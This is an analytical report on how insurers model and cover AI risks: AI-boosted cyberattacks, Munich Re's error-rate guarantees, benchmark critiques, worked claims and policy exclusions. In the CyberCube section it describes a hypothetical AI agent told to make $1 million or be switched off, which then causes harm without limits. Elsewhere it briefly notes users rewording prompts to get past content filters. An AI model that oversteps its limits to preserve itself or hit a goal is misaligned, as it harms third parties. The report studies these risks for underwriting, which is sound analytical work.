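The paper does not estimate the loss from any of the routes. It suggests questions for underwriters to ask, such as how a customer secures any sensitive datasets it has gathered for research and whether its security systems use AI. The answers could help an insurer count the customers that share an exposure, which is the second step in the catastrophe model above.

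### Adjusting the stages of an attack

In November 2024, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube matched advances in generative AI to the modules of CyberCube's catastrophe model and described how each module might change, according to Guy Carpenter's *Outlook On AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities*. They thought traditional models, which rely on past data, might no longer be enough if AI allowed attacks to change and spread much faster.

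They based the analysis on the "kill chain", a standard way to divide an attack into stages. An attacker studies the target, builds a weapon such as a malicious file, delivers it, breaks in, moves around and does damage. One example in CyberCube's summary of the *Outlook* is polymorphic malware, which keeps altering its code so that security software doesn't recognise it. In a model, this malware would raise the attacker's chance of getting through the stages where such software normally stops an attack.

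Small improvements at each stage of an attack can have a large combined effect. Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50% chance of passing each one. The whole attack succeeds 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 60%, the attack succeeds 0.6⁵ of the time, or about 8%, so the same number of attempts causes about 2.5 times as many losses. But because the attacker has to pass every stage, defenders could cancel the entire gain by cutting the chance at just one stage from 60% to 24%.

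That calculation treats the stages as independent, which they may not be. A company that is careless about email is probably careless about passwords too. The calculation also leaves out the number of attempts, which AI can increase by making each attack cheaper.

The two firms thought that training data tended to favour defenders, because security vendors can learn from activity inside their customers' systems, which attackers can't easily see. Lloyd's had expected attackers to gain more, mainly because they have stronger incentives. Both views can be right if vendors build good tools but many companies are slow to install them. That would fit the study's prediction of a wider gap between companies that use AI in their defences and those that don't.

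Neither firm's summary gives figures for how far AI raises the chance of passing a stage, how many more firms an attack would reach, or how the 1-in-200-year loss would change. The study identifies which parts of the model to adjust, which is a necessary step, but an underwriter could not use it to change a price.

In its March 2026 follow-up, Guy Carpenter still called the overall effect uncertain. It expected AI to speed up both small attacks and those that hit many firms, within existing scenarios, but expected better defences to offset at least part of this. It thought existing models were flexible enough to incorporate new trends. Companies were still using AI mostly for analysis and efficiency, so an interruption to AI services would not necessarily cause a large accumulation of cyber claims. It saw a bigger gap in silent AI cover outside cyber insurance, which the industry still had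 to identify and start to model.

### CyberCube's odds of a bad year

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. CyberCube responded with an article about how much insurers' results could change within a year. Most cyber policies last 12 months, so an insurer that has underestimated the risk usually can't charge more until they expire.

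CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives a 25% chance that an insurer's loss ratio will be 10 points higher than planned, a 10% chance that it will be 20 points higher, and a chance in the low single digits that it will be 30 points higher. The increases are presumably minimums.

The effect on an insurer with $100 million of premium depends on how much profit it expected. Suppose it planned for $53 million of claims, in line with the American cyber market's loss ratio in 2025, and $36 million of expenses, close to the expense ratio for Lloyd's as a whole that year. It would expect a profit of $11 million before investment income.

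| Rise in loss ratio | CyberCube's probability | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $53 million | $11 million profit |
| 10 points | 25% | $63 million | $1 million profit |
| 20 points | 10% | $73 million | $9 million loss |
| 30 points | Low single digits | $83 million | $19 million loss |

This insurer has about a one-in-four chance of losing nearly all its profit in a given year, and a one-in-ten chance of a clear loss. If the years were independent, it would have a 68% chance of at least one 10-point rise in four years.

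These odds come from the settings that CyberCube's models already had, so they are not an estimate of what Mythos will do. CyberCube called Mythos a good reason to review its assumptions about volatility, but did not publish the result of such a review. An underwriter who thinks Mythos made attacks more likely should therefore raise the odds.

CyberCube compares the situation with 2019, when attackers could exploit BlueKeep, a serious new flaw in Windows, and ransomware gangs began renting out their tools on a large scale. It says that loss ratios in the American cyber market rose by an average of 30 points that year, which made the business unprofitable, and that insurers only grasped the scale of the problem in early 2020, when the 2019 accounts came out. They then raised prices quickly and tightened underwriting more slowly.

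So an event that CyberCube gives a low single-digit chance has already happened once in the short history of cyber insurance. That doesn't prove the odds are too low, because at 3% a year the chance of at least one such rise in a decade is about 26%. The comparison is also inexact, because the odds are for results measured against an insurer's plan, while the 2019 figure is a market average. A single insurer's results are usually more volatile than the market's, so a rise of 30 points should be more common for one insurer than for the market as a whole.

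The odds include only changes in how often losses happen and how much they cost, but CyberCube warns that falling prices could also make large rises in the loss ratio more likely. S&P Global (2026) reports that cyber prices fell 5.8% at Beazley's largest Lloyd's syndicate in 2025. A fall of that size would add about three percentage points to a 53% loss ratio. If the insurer had expected the fall, its plan would already include those points, but a faster fall than it expected would add to any rise that attackers caused.

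Even the 30-point rise is far smaller than the loss from a cyber catastrophe. Guy Carpenter's range for a 1-in-200-year loss equals between 120 points of loss ratio, if worldwide premiums are $13 billion, and 370 points, if they are $9 billion. The claims of 2019 came mostly from separate ransomware attacks on many companies. AI could make such years more common by helping ordinary criminals, without making a single huge event more likely.

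CyberCube's catastrophe model has a "High" frequency mode that simulates more cyber events, on the assumption that attacks have become easier or that attackers are less worried about causing visible disruption. CyberCube thought both might now be true. The company didn't say how many events the mode adds or how it changes the 1-in-200-year loss.

The article also says attacks could come from people who don't think of themselves as attackers. In its example, someone tells an AI agent to make $1 million within 48 hours or be switched off, and sets no limits on how. Such an attack would have no criminal planner to keep it small. Lloyd's relied on there being such planners when it argued in 2024 that most attacks would stay contained.

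### Everest's case for calm

Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest, took a much calmer view in June 2026. People feared that AI would let hackers bring down Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but Williamson considered this "way, way, way out of the tail", according to Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026). He meant that such an attack was too improbable to belong even in the tail, the end of the loss curve that contains the rarest and largest losses.

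Williamson argued that the frightening demonstrations of Mythos involved companies with no defences, that defenders were also using AI widely, and that criminals could not build such a model on their own.

The first point is partly right, since AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. But Anthropic also said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, which large companies maintain and defend.

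Criminals can use open models, which were only months behind the best closed models at hacking, so the point about building a model matters less than it seems.

Williamson's argument about defence is stronger. Anthropic gave large technology and security companies early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. A cloud provider such as Microsoft has the staff and money to use that access well, which makes it a less promising target than most of its customers. CyberCube agreed that early access would help, but thought that flaws might remain in less widely used software and doubted that defenders would keep their lead for long.

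Everest sells cyber cover, and its chief executive, Williamson, had good reason to sound confident at a conference held by S&P Global Ratings, which judges insurers' financial strength. But Williamson called this a personal view of "a very fluid situation" and gave no probability, so the view can't be compared directly with CyberCube's odds.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Williamson was talking about one enormous event, while CyberCube's odds cover everything that can raise an insurer's losses in a year, including many small claims. A 20-point rise could therefore happen without an attack on Azure. A provider can also cause a cloud outage by mistake, so the cloud scenario at Lloyd's would still be worth running even if Williamson is right.

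Even if attackers and defenders gain equally overall, some insurers could lose. For example, if 100 companies each have a 10% chance of a claim in a year, the expected number of claims is ten. If half of them adopt good AI defences and their chance falls to 5%, while the other half do nothing and theirs rises to 15%, the expected number is still ten. But an insurer that covers only the companies that did nothing would see its expected claims rise by 50%, and it won't know which half it covers unless it asks customers about their defences.

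## Munich Re's method of insuring measured model error

Munich Re starts by testing the particular AI model it is about to insure, whereas a catastrophe model starts from events that its makers assume could happen. Its first such policy, in 2018, covered a fraud-detection model, and it insured its first large language model in 2019. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, published in February 2024, explains how the company would extend the method to models that generate text or images. The paper covers what a model produces, but not the actions of AI agents.

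### Guaranteeing an error rate

A conventional machine learning model usually does one task whose answers can be checked, such as deciding whether a card payment is fraudulent. Munich Re's staff review how the developer trains, monitors and updates the model, then use records of past predictions to estimate how often it will be wrong. They also run stress tests and check how the error rate varies over time and between groups of cases (Prosiegel, *Insuring AI*, presentation to actuaries, 2023). The premium depends on the model's quality and stability (Munich Re, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

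The developer can then guarantee its customers a level of performance. In one of Munich Re's examples, a developer guarantees that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions, and Munich Re pays for the losses if the model falls short. The podcast Data Science Conversations lists a 99.9% guarantee for preventing card fraud and a 100% guarantee for detecting faults in solar panels. Barker, which values luxury assets used as loan collateral, pays the difference when a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that promise.

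According to a Financial Times report summarised alongside Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, American mortgage lenders that use AI to screen credit have explored cover for extra defaults caused by the AI's errors. The cover would not include defaults caused by a recession.

Prosiegel compares this method to reinsurance that pays when an insurer's claims are higher than expected. A model that makes thousands of predictions has an expected number of errors, and Munich Re insures against errors beyond that number.

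### What a breach of the guarantee means

In a hypothetical example, an AI tool reads 10,000 leases a year and extracts the renewal date from each. Tests suggest it gets 2% of the dates wrong, and the developer guarantees an error rate of no more than 3%, or 300 errors a year. If the errors are independent, the expected number is 200, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14. A count of 300 is therefore about seven standard deviations above the expected number. The chance of that by bad luck is less than one in a billion, so the model or its inputs have almost certainly changed, unless the 2% estimate was wrong.

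The 2% could easily be wrong if the test was small. Ten errors in 500 test leases give an estimate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1.1% to 3.6%, so the tool might breach its guarantee from the first day. With 200 errors in 10,000 test leases, the range narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%.

The insurer is therefore mostly covering the risk that something changes or that the test was misleading, rather than bad luck. With a 100% guarantee, by contrast, the insurer would have to pay for about 200 errors in a normal year and charge for them in the premium.

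The payment also depends on whether it covers every error or only those above the threshold. If the tool makes 450 errors at £400 each, the 150 above the threshold cost £60,000 and all 450 cost £180,000. Prosiegel's comparison suggests that Munich Re would pay the smaller amount, but in the 2024 paper Munich Re promises to pay "the losses incurred" without specifying which losses.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the leases come from 100 landlords with 100 leases each, and the tool reads each landlord's standard form either always correctly or always wrongly. The expected number of errors is still 200, but the standard deviation rises to 140. The chance of more than 300 errors is now about 14%, so an insurer that assumed independence would charge far too little.

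It also assumes that customers keep using the tool in the same way. If the tool gets 1% of short leases and 11% of long ones wrong, then 9,000 short leases and 1,000 long ones produce 90 + 110 = 200 errors. If the next year's batch has 7,000 short leases and 3,000 long ones, the total is 70 + 330 = 400. The tool has breached its guarantee, though its error rate on each type of lease is unchanged. Statisticians call this change in the mix of inputs covariate shift. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. The podcast mentions AI house valuations that failed to adjust when prices fell.

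### When a supplier updates the model

Many AI products rely on a foundation model that another company maintains and can change with little notice. If an update raised the error rate for short leases from 1% to 3%, the original mix would produce 270 + 110 = 380 errors. Munich Re cites research that found GPT-4's performance had worsened over time, and notes that customers often can't tell when or how a supplier has changed its model.

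Munich Re would therefore require closer monitoring of products built on someone else's model. It could also pause the cover when it expects or detects a significant decline in the foundation model's performance, adjust the guaranteed threshold, or change the fee.

These terms protect the insurer but reduce the customer's cover. In the lease example, the policy would pay almost only if something changed, and a supplier's update is one of the most likely changes. If Munich Re pauses the policy as soon as it detects a decline, the customer is covered for errors made before the pause but must bear the cost of later ones or stop using the tool. The cover is worth more to a company that can switch suppliers quickly.

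### Extending the method to generative AI

Error is harder to measure in a lease summary, which can be misleading in many ways, than in a renewal date, which is either right or wrong. Munich Re proposes something to count for each of five risks.

| Risk | What to measure | What triggers payment | Difficulty that Munich Re acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (false output) | Error rate on one defined task | Damage, together with errors above the threshold | Often no single correct answer; people may notice errors late |
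| Harmful content | Rate of output that meets an agreed definition of harmful | The same | Needs a very clear definition; users can get around filters |
| Bias | Gap between groups on an agreed fairness metric | Apparently, a gap above the threshold | Metrics conflict with one another and with the law |
| Privacy | Success rate of simulated attacks | A violation under an agreed, narrow definition | Legal definitions of personal information are broad |
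| Copyright | Rate of output too similar to protected work | A violation under an agreed, narrow definition | Courts have not settled which similarities infringe |

Munich Re would test for hallucination on a single task, have the developer restrict the topics and format of users' questions, and design the evaluation with the developer. The test should cover every kind of input or a representative sample. Where medical or legal data are too sensitive to share, continuous feedback from people could replace some of the testing.

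The double trigger can leave a customer with a large uninsured loss. If the lease tool made 250 errors and one of them cost a client £2 million, the error rate would be 2.5% and the policy would pay nothing. Cover under a professional indemnity policy does not depend on how often the professional is wrong.

Munich Re treats harmful content as another form of underperformance. But people who want instructions for building a bomb will keep rewording the question until they get an answer, so the failure rate for ordinary users may be a poor guide to the rate for hostile ones. A test would need to include hostile users, and the insurer would have to guess how many there will be.

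**Bias.** Suppose 80% of loan applicants in one group would repay, and 50% in another. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would make no mistakes, but it would fail a test that required equal approval rates. The insurer and customer must choose a metric, and a court may prefer a different one. Munich Re acknowledges that a company could lose a discrimination lawsuit even if its model passed the agreed test. It doesn't say clearly whether the policy would pay in that case. The agreed threshold suggests that it wouldn't, but Munich Re also warns that class actions could cause the insurer sizeable losses.

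Munich Re's researchers have since worked on one possible metric for fairness. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce ranges of predictions that stay the same if a person's protected characteristic, such as race, is changed, and that still contain the right answer at the specified rate. This makes one definition of fairness easier to test, but courts may not adopt that definition.

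**Privacy.** Testers would try to extract private data or find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Munich Re would use their success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. It would also need to estimate the number of real attacks, since a 2% success rate means two breaches from 100 attacks and 20 from 1,000. Developers can instead train a model with differential privacy, which adds noise to the data and puts a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal, but makes it somewhat less accurate.

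**Copyright.** Munich Re would give the model a representative sample of prompts and count the outputs that are too similar to protected work. In *Safer Prompts* (Reißinger, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Munich Re and a Munich university gave the image model Stable Diffusion 2 the captions of 5,000 of its training images. For 67 captions, or 1.3%, the model produced an image that scored above 0.85 for similarity to a training image. When the researchers generated 75 more images from each of those 67 captions, 41% scored above 0.85. An insurer could thus measure a rate of about 1% or 41% for the same model, depending on which prompts it sampled.

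The researchers then reworded the 67 prompts. Step-by-step instructions to be original cut the rate from 41% to 9.6%, although the images were less attractive. Listing what to avoid cut it only to 35%. An insurer could reasonably make the step-by-step wording a condition of cover. But the researchers compared the images with only 12 million of the model's roughly 2.3 billion training images, so they may have missed some copies. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (Sarna, Li and von Gablenz, 2025), a follow-up, tested combinations of these techniques on several models.

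Even with an accurate rate, the cost of infringement is uncertain. Munich Re puts damages in the United States at up to $30,000 per infringement, or $150,000 if it was wilful, so 50 infringing images could cost up to $1.5 million, or $7.5 million if the infringement was wilful. In 2024 the company planned to insure measured performance until the law became clearer, and full liability later. It now sells a policy that covers lawsuits, including legal costs, over AI output that is "substantially similar" to protected work (Munich Re).

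### Research on estimating the error rate

Michael von Gablenz, who heads Munich Re's AI insurance team, says in the company's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that it uses its research with universities to develop its pricing, underwriting and controls on accumulation. Much of this research relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. A user normally chooses how often the range should contain the true value, say 90% of the time, and the technique determines how wide the range must be.

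*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) reversed this by fixing the range and calculating how often the true value would fall outside it, which is what the insurer of a guarantee needs to know. For example, if 30 of 999 past battery-health predictions missed by more than the permitted margin, the estimate is (30 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 3.1%. Adding 1 to both numbers makes the estimate slightly cautious. The paper proves that, on average, the basic version of the method does not understate the true failure rate, whatever the distribution of the data.

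The proof also works for covariate shift if the insurer gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. It doesn't work for concept drift, because it assumes that the same input still leads to the same outcomes. An insurer that knew about a rise in long leases could therefore adjust for it, but not for a change in the law that made old answers wrong.

*An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to models that sort things into categories. These models give a confidence score with each answer, but the scores are often too high, so an insurer that trusted them would charge too little. The adapted method gave cautious estimates in experiments, though the researchers could not prove that it always would.

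Error rates are harder to predict for language models. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They used standard conformal prediction, which is meant to produce a set of answers that includes the right one a chosen percentage of the time, in this case 90%. They calibrated it on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. For several models, the sets included the right answer less than 90% of the time in more than half of the pairs. Giving more weight to calibration questions similar to those in the new subject improved the results, but it required a sample of the new questions and usually produced larger sets of answers.

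Each question had only six possible answers, and the researchers acknowledge that free text will need new ways to score errors. Their solution therefore doesn't yet apply to the chatbots and writing tools that the 2024 paper proposes to insure.

Munich Re's researchers have also tested whether different models make the same mistakes, which matters to an insurer that guarantees many of them. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found that errors were correlated, especially between models with similar designs. Language models trained for the same financial task showed more widespread correlations than image models did. They also found that products built on the same foundation model tended to do well or badly together. This result comes from comparing average error rates across foundation models, so it does not show that two products would fail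 on the same day.

### Gallagher Re's objection to benchmarks

In June 2026 Gallagher Re argued that benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to test AI models, are a poor basis for pricing insurance. It wrote that they are "not designed to predict real-world loss" (quoted in Risk & Insurance, *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, 2026). A model with a high score can still misread instructions or give inconsistent answers. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. The scores also don't show whether many customers' systems would fail together.

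Top benchmark scores have also become too close to help an underwriter choose between customers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, where one percentage point is fewer than two problems. Two companies that use the same model would have the same score even if one used it to write advertisements and the other to calculate drug doses.

Munich Re had made a similar point in 2024. GPT-4 did better than 99% of people on the verbal part of an American graduate admissions test but could not solve complex problems in programming contests, so no single threshold would suit all its uses. Munich Re therefore tested each customer's product on its own task, which largely avoids the problem of developers training on public tests. This is close to the testing Gallagher Re wants, which uses realistic and hostile inputs and continues as models change.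 The two firms disagree mainly about whether better tests are already good enough to sell cover.

Some of Gallagher Re's objections apply to Munich Re's method too. People can ask a chatbot almost anything, so no sample covers every input, and restricting what they can ask makes the product less useful. Testing products one at a time also can't show how many would fail together.

Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, also asked what happens when developers keep their most capable models from evaluators, as Anthropic did with Mythos. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock told Insurance Business. That claim is too strong for a performance guarantee, because a customer with access to the model can let the insurer test the finished product. It is more convincing for cyber insurance, where the insurer needs to know what attackers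 could do with a model that neither it nor its customers can use. AISI had tested Mythos and published results, though.

Poor access raises the price. If the insurer of the lease tool could test only 500 leases, it might charge for a 3.6% error rate instead of 2%, or 80% more, even if the tool was as good as its developer believed. Broad testing can be cheap. Risk & Insurance reported that one set of benchmarks cost just under $5,000 to run on Claude Opus 4.6. However, an insurer would have to pay again after each update and add tests for the customer's own task.

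Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re asked whether insurers should price AI liability from lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them" (The Royal Gazette). Munich Re tests the systems, but only evidence of actual losses, such as lawsuits, can show whether its method works. Neither its 2024 paper nor its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the claims paid since 2018, so outsiders can't compare the error rates it measured with the losses that followed.

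## Worked claims, policy wordings and the limits insurers offer

An AI model's error rate does not show which insurer pays for its mistakes. A performance guarantee settles this in advance, but most companies that use AI have only ordinary business policies, which insurers wrote with fires, injuries, hackers and careless professionals in mind. Several firms have therefore worked out, for individual AI failures, which policy might cover each one. Insurers' wordings and products are also evidence, because they show which AI losses insurers agree to pay for, and up to what amount.

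### Munich Re's imagined failures

Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024) first draws on 137 mostly American lawsuits from a university database of AI cases. Most were still in progress, so Munich Re could not tell what such cases cost. It used hypothetical failures instead, and considered for each policy what triggers a payment, which losses the insurer promises to cover, and which exclusions remove some of that cover.

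In one case, an AI system that controls a chemical process pushes it past its safety limits, and the runaway reaction starts a fire that injures employees and bystanders. Munich Re thinks the owner's property policy would probably pay for the fire damage, its general liability policy for the bystanders' injuries, and its workers' compensation policy for the employees' injuries. A single mistake could therefore use up the limits of all three policies.

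The company that supplied the AI may be in a worse position, because it could buy both general liability and technology errors and omissions policies and still have no cover for injury or property damage its product causes. Many general liability policies exclude injury and damage that arise from selling or licensing software. Technology errors and omissions policies, which cover suppliers whose products fail, typically exclude injury and property damage.

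In another case, a bank replaces its human property valuers with AI. Suppose the AI values a £200,000 home at £280,000 and the bank lends 80% of that, or £224,000. If the borrower defaults and the home sells for £200,000, the bank loses £24,000. Munich Re puts the loss at the whole gap between the valuation and the true value, which would be £80,000 here, but the borrower's deposit absorbs most of that. The bank could have claimed on a negligent human valuer's professional indemnity insurance, but it has nobody to claim against when its own AI makes the mistake, and Munich Re thinks none of the bank's usual policies would pay. The AI could also repeat the error across many valuations.

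In the third case, a small plumbing business asks an image generator for "two Italian plumbers" and gets a picture very like Super Mario. The owner puts it on a car, and Nintendo sues. General liability policies often cover accidental copyright infringement in advertising, so Munich Re thought such a policy might pay, though it considered cover for these cases uncertain.

These answers are informed opinions, as Munich Re acknowledges. It found that brokers and an insurer had studied the same question and reached contradictory conclusions. Its own paper is not quite consistent either. In a case about cars with faulty axles, it says general liability insurance will usually cover a recall, but it also lists recalls among the losses that policies may exclude.

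### The chatbot that gave false warranties

The main worked claim in Lockton Re and Armilla's *Ready or Not* involves a customer-service chatbot that makes incorrect warranty commitments. Nobody breaks into the system or acts maliciously. Lockton Re (2026) calls the resulting financial and regulatory exposure "material" in its announcement but doesn't give a figure.

In a hypothetical example, a retailer sells boilers with a two-year warranty, but its chatbot tells 20,000 buyers that the warranty lasts five years. If 10% of those boilers need a repair in the extra three years, at an average of £400, honouring the promise would cost 20,000 × 0.10 × £400, or £800,000.

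The retailer might try to disown the promise, as Air Canada did after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a discount after travelling. Munich Re recounts that a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay, even though the chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

The retailer would probably try its cyber policy first. According to a fuller account of *Ready or Not* in Carrier Management, a magazine for insurance executives, some cyber insurers cover specific AI risks, but only when a traditional cyber event such as a data breach or ransomware causes the loss. The retailer has had no such event. Some cyber policies also cover technology that fails to perform as intended, but in Munich Re's view the mistakes would have to be bad or frequent enough to make the AI pointless, so a chatbot that is usually right would not qualify. Cyber policies also typically exclude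 liabilities that a company takes on by contract, which would include a warranty.

Professional liability cover is little better. Insurers have added clauses for an "AI services wrongful act" to some technology errors and omissions policies, but according to Carrier Management these are for companies that develop AI, not those that use it. The chatbot's supplier might have such a policy, but the retailer would benefit only if it could show that the supplier was legally at fault.

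General liability insurance covers injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation. A bill for boiler repairs is none of these, so the retailer would probably bear the whole £800,000.

Armilla's own policy is meant for this kind of loss, but it might not pay either. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Begin Covering AI Mishap-Related Losses*, Armilla said its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss from selling tickets at the discounted price only if the chatbot's performance met a condition. Michael Giuliano of McGill and Partners, a risk adviser, told GARP, an association of risk managers, that the product is closer to a performance guarantee than to traditional insurance. It pays when a chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters" and this causes a financial loss. A chatbot's owner might therefore be uninsured for a single expensive mistake if the chatbot stays within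 its agreed error rate.

Lockton Re and Armilla had a commercial reason to choose a claim that falls between existing policies. Chubb, which sells most of those policies, takes nearly the opposite view in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*. It tells customers to treat AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils" and expects many AI incidents to lead to ordinary claims for fraud, negligent advice or injury. A chatbot that leaks personal data, for example, still causes a privacy claim. Both views can be right, because a leak and a false warranty are different losses. They disagree about how many AI losses will be of each kind, and a single worked claim is not enough evidence to settle that.

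A worked claim also leaves out how often such losses happen. An insurer that covers 10,000 similar retailers would face 1,000 claims a year, totalling £800 million, if one retailer in ten had the £800,000 loss, but only one claim if one in 10,000 did. Nor does the worked claim show whether the 1,000 losses would be spread over the year or all happen in the same week because the retailers used the same chatbot. Lockton Re and Armilla discuss shared models elsewhere in their study, but the warranty claim concerns one company.

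### How Lloyd's wordings treat AI

Many policies at Lloyd's contain a standard clause that sets out how much cyber risk the insurer accepts. The Lloyd's Market Association drafts model versions of these clauses. In 2024 it reviewed how they would apply to AI losses, and later extended the review to wordings published up to November 2025.

Because the association treats AI as software, AI falls under the clauses' definition of a "Computer System", which includes systems that belong to the customer "or any other party", so a supplier's chatbot counts too. The association then rated the insurer's possible exposure to AI losses under each clause:

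| Rating | What the clause does |
|---|---|
| Low | Excludes cyber risks completely |
| Medium | Excludes them but restores some cover, or grants cover with a limitation |
| High | Grants full cover, with no restriction specific to cyber |

Suppose an AI heating controller overheats a warehouse. The fire does £4 million of damage, and the fault also wipes stock records that cost £1 million to rebuild. Under a low-rated clause, which gives the warehouse the least cover, the insurer would probably pay nothing. Under a medium-rated clause that restores cover for fire, it would pay £4 million, and under a high-rated clause £5 million, subject to the rest of the policy.

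The ratings suggest that Lloyd's insurers have less silent AI cover than the lack of AI wording implies. A policy that never mentions AI may still exclude most AI losses through its cyber clause. But defining AI as a computer system doesn't settle every case. If an architect approves a faulty drawing that an AI system produced, the insurer could blame the computer and the client could blame the architect. The association says its ratings are indicative and the real exposure depends on the wording and the circumstances. It doesn't say how many policies contain each clause, so nobody can use the ratings to calculate a market total.

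Small differences in wording also matter outside Lloyd's. Many employment practices policies, which cover claims such as discrimination in hiring, refer to "natural persons", according to Carrier Management. This wording could limit cover when a model, rather than a person, rejects an applicant.

### What 600 insurance buyers want

Customers seem keen for insurers to fill the gaps. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, report a survey for the Geneva Association, an international body of insurance chief executives. In February 2025 the survey polled people who made or influenced their organisation's insurance decisions, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

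More than 90% of respondents wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. They most wanted to insure against cybersecurity risks, followed by liability to customers and suppliers.

These figures probably overstate demand. The survey included only organisations that already used generative AI and had bought insurance within three years. The price question didn't specify a policy limit or the losses covered, and respondents didn't have to pay. Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. They also cite a forecast from the consultancy Deloitte that AI insurance could be a $4.7 billion market by 2032, only about a third to a half of what the world spent on cyber insurance in 2022.

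More than 60% of medium and large firms believed their current policies covered generative AI risks. Some may be right, since Chubb would agree that many AI losses are ordinary claims. But in the same year, underwriters told the Lloyd's Market Association that they often couldn't tell whether a customer used AI, so many of these firms are probably relying on silent cover that their insurers never priced.

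Firms that had suffered severe AI failures wanted cover more than others did. This worries insurers, because if they set a premium for the average firm but mostly accident-prone firms buy, the premiums won't cover the claims.

### Two verdicts on insurability

Jia and colleagues also graded generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk, a longer version of the six that Leung and colleagues use. They gave one of three grades on each criterion: minimal challenges, some challenges, or a violation under traditional insurance models. They graded generative AI as a whole, so the grades don't show whether copyright claims, for example, are easier to insure than claims over bad advice.

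All the worst grades were for actuarial criteria, which cover the randomness, size and frequency of losses and how much the insurer knows about the customer. The researchers stress that losses could be very large and that insurers struggle to check how customers manage their AI. They expect data on frequency to become less scarce in the medium term. They regard older AI that only classifies or predicts as relatively insurable. They describe all the grades as subjective.

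Leung and colleagues are more optimistic about at least one generative AI risk, hallucination, which they judge substantially meets all six of their conditions. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups apply the condition on the worst possible loss. Leung and colleagues consider the loss bounded because a contract or policy limit caps it, while Jia and colleagues look at how much damage the failure could do. If a diagnosis tool's errors lead to £300 million in patient claims and the hospital's policy limit is £10 million, the limit bounds the insurer's loss but not the hospital's. By Leung and colleagues' standard, an insurer can bound almost any single risk by offering a small enough limit.

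### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues' May 2026 map of AI cover is the most detailed so far. It pairs each of 55 AI threats, such as deepfake fraud and biased output, with each of 26 insurance products, endorsements (clauses that amend a policy) and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 pairs from public material.

| Public position | Pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
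|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position | 969 | – |

The coders usually counted a threat as covered if a product's web page named it, whatever the contract might say, so the table can't show that insurers cover about half of AI risk. Leung and colleagues therefore call the affirmative figure an upper bound.

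The choice of products also affects the result. Fourteen of the 26 offer AI cover, which helps explain why about half the positions are affirmative. Testudo, an agency that began underwriting AI liability in January 2026, has one column, while standard cyber insurance from AIG, Chubb, Beazley and many others shares one. Weighting the columns by premium would change the result considerably.

The coders also took a narrow reading of Verisk's standard wording, one of the most important exclusions. They counted it as excluding three threats, but accept that it could exclude many more. Broader wording from the insurer W. R. Berkley excludes 39. If Verisk's also excluded 39, and the extra 36 pairs had no position before, the number of exclusions would rise to 127 and the affirmative share would fall to 49%.

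The number of products covering each risk also does not match the number of recorded incidents. A companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Yet seven products cover drift, while three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift rarely makes the news, so some incidents surely went unreported. Still, insurers may be covering the risks they can measure rather than those that cause the most incidents.

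### Exclusions since 2025

In 2024 Munich Re wrote that insurers had not begun to exclude AI expressly, but predicted that they would. By late 2025 AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed.

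*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions of Verisk's January 2026 exclusions, all for general liability insurance. The first excludes injury, property damage, and advertising wrongs, such as defamation, that arise out of generative AI. The second excludes only the advertising wrongs, and the third applies to cover for a company's products and finished work.

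In the imagined cases, the first two versions would remove the general liability cover that might have helped the plumber against Nintendo. They would make no difference to cover for the false warranties, because general liability insurance probably wouldn't have paid for those.

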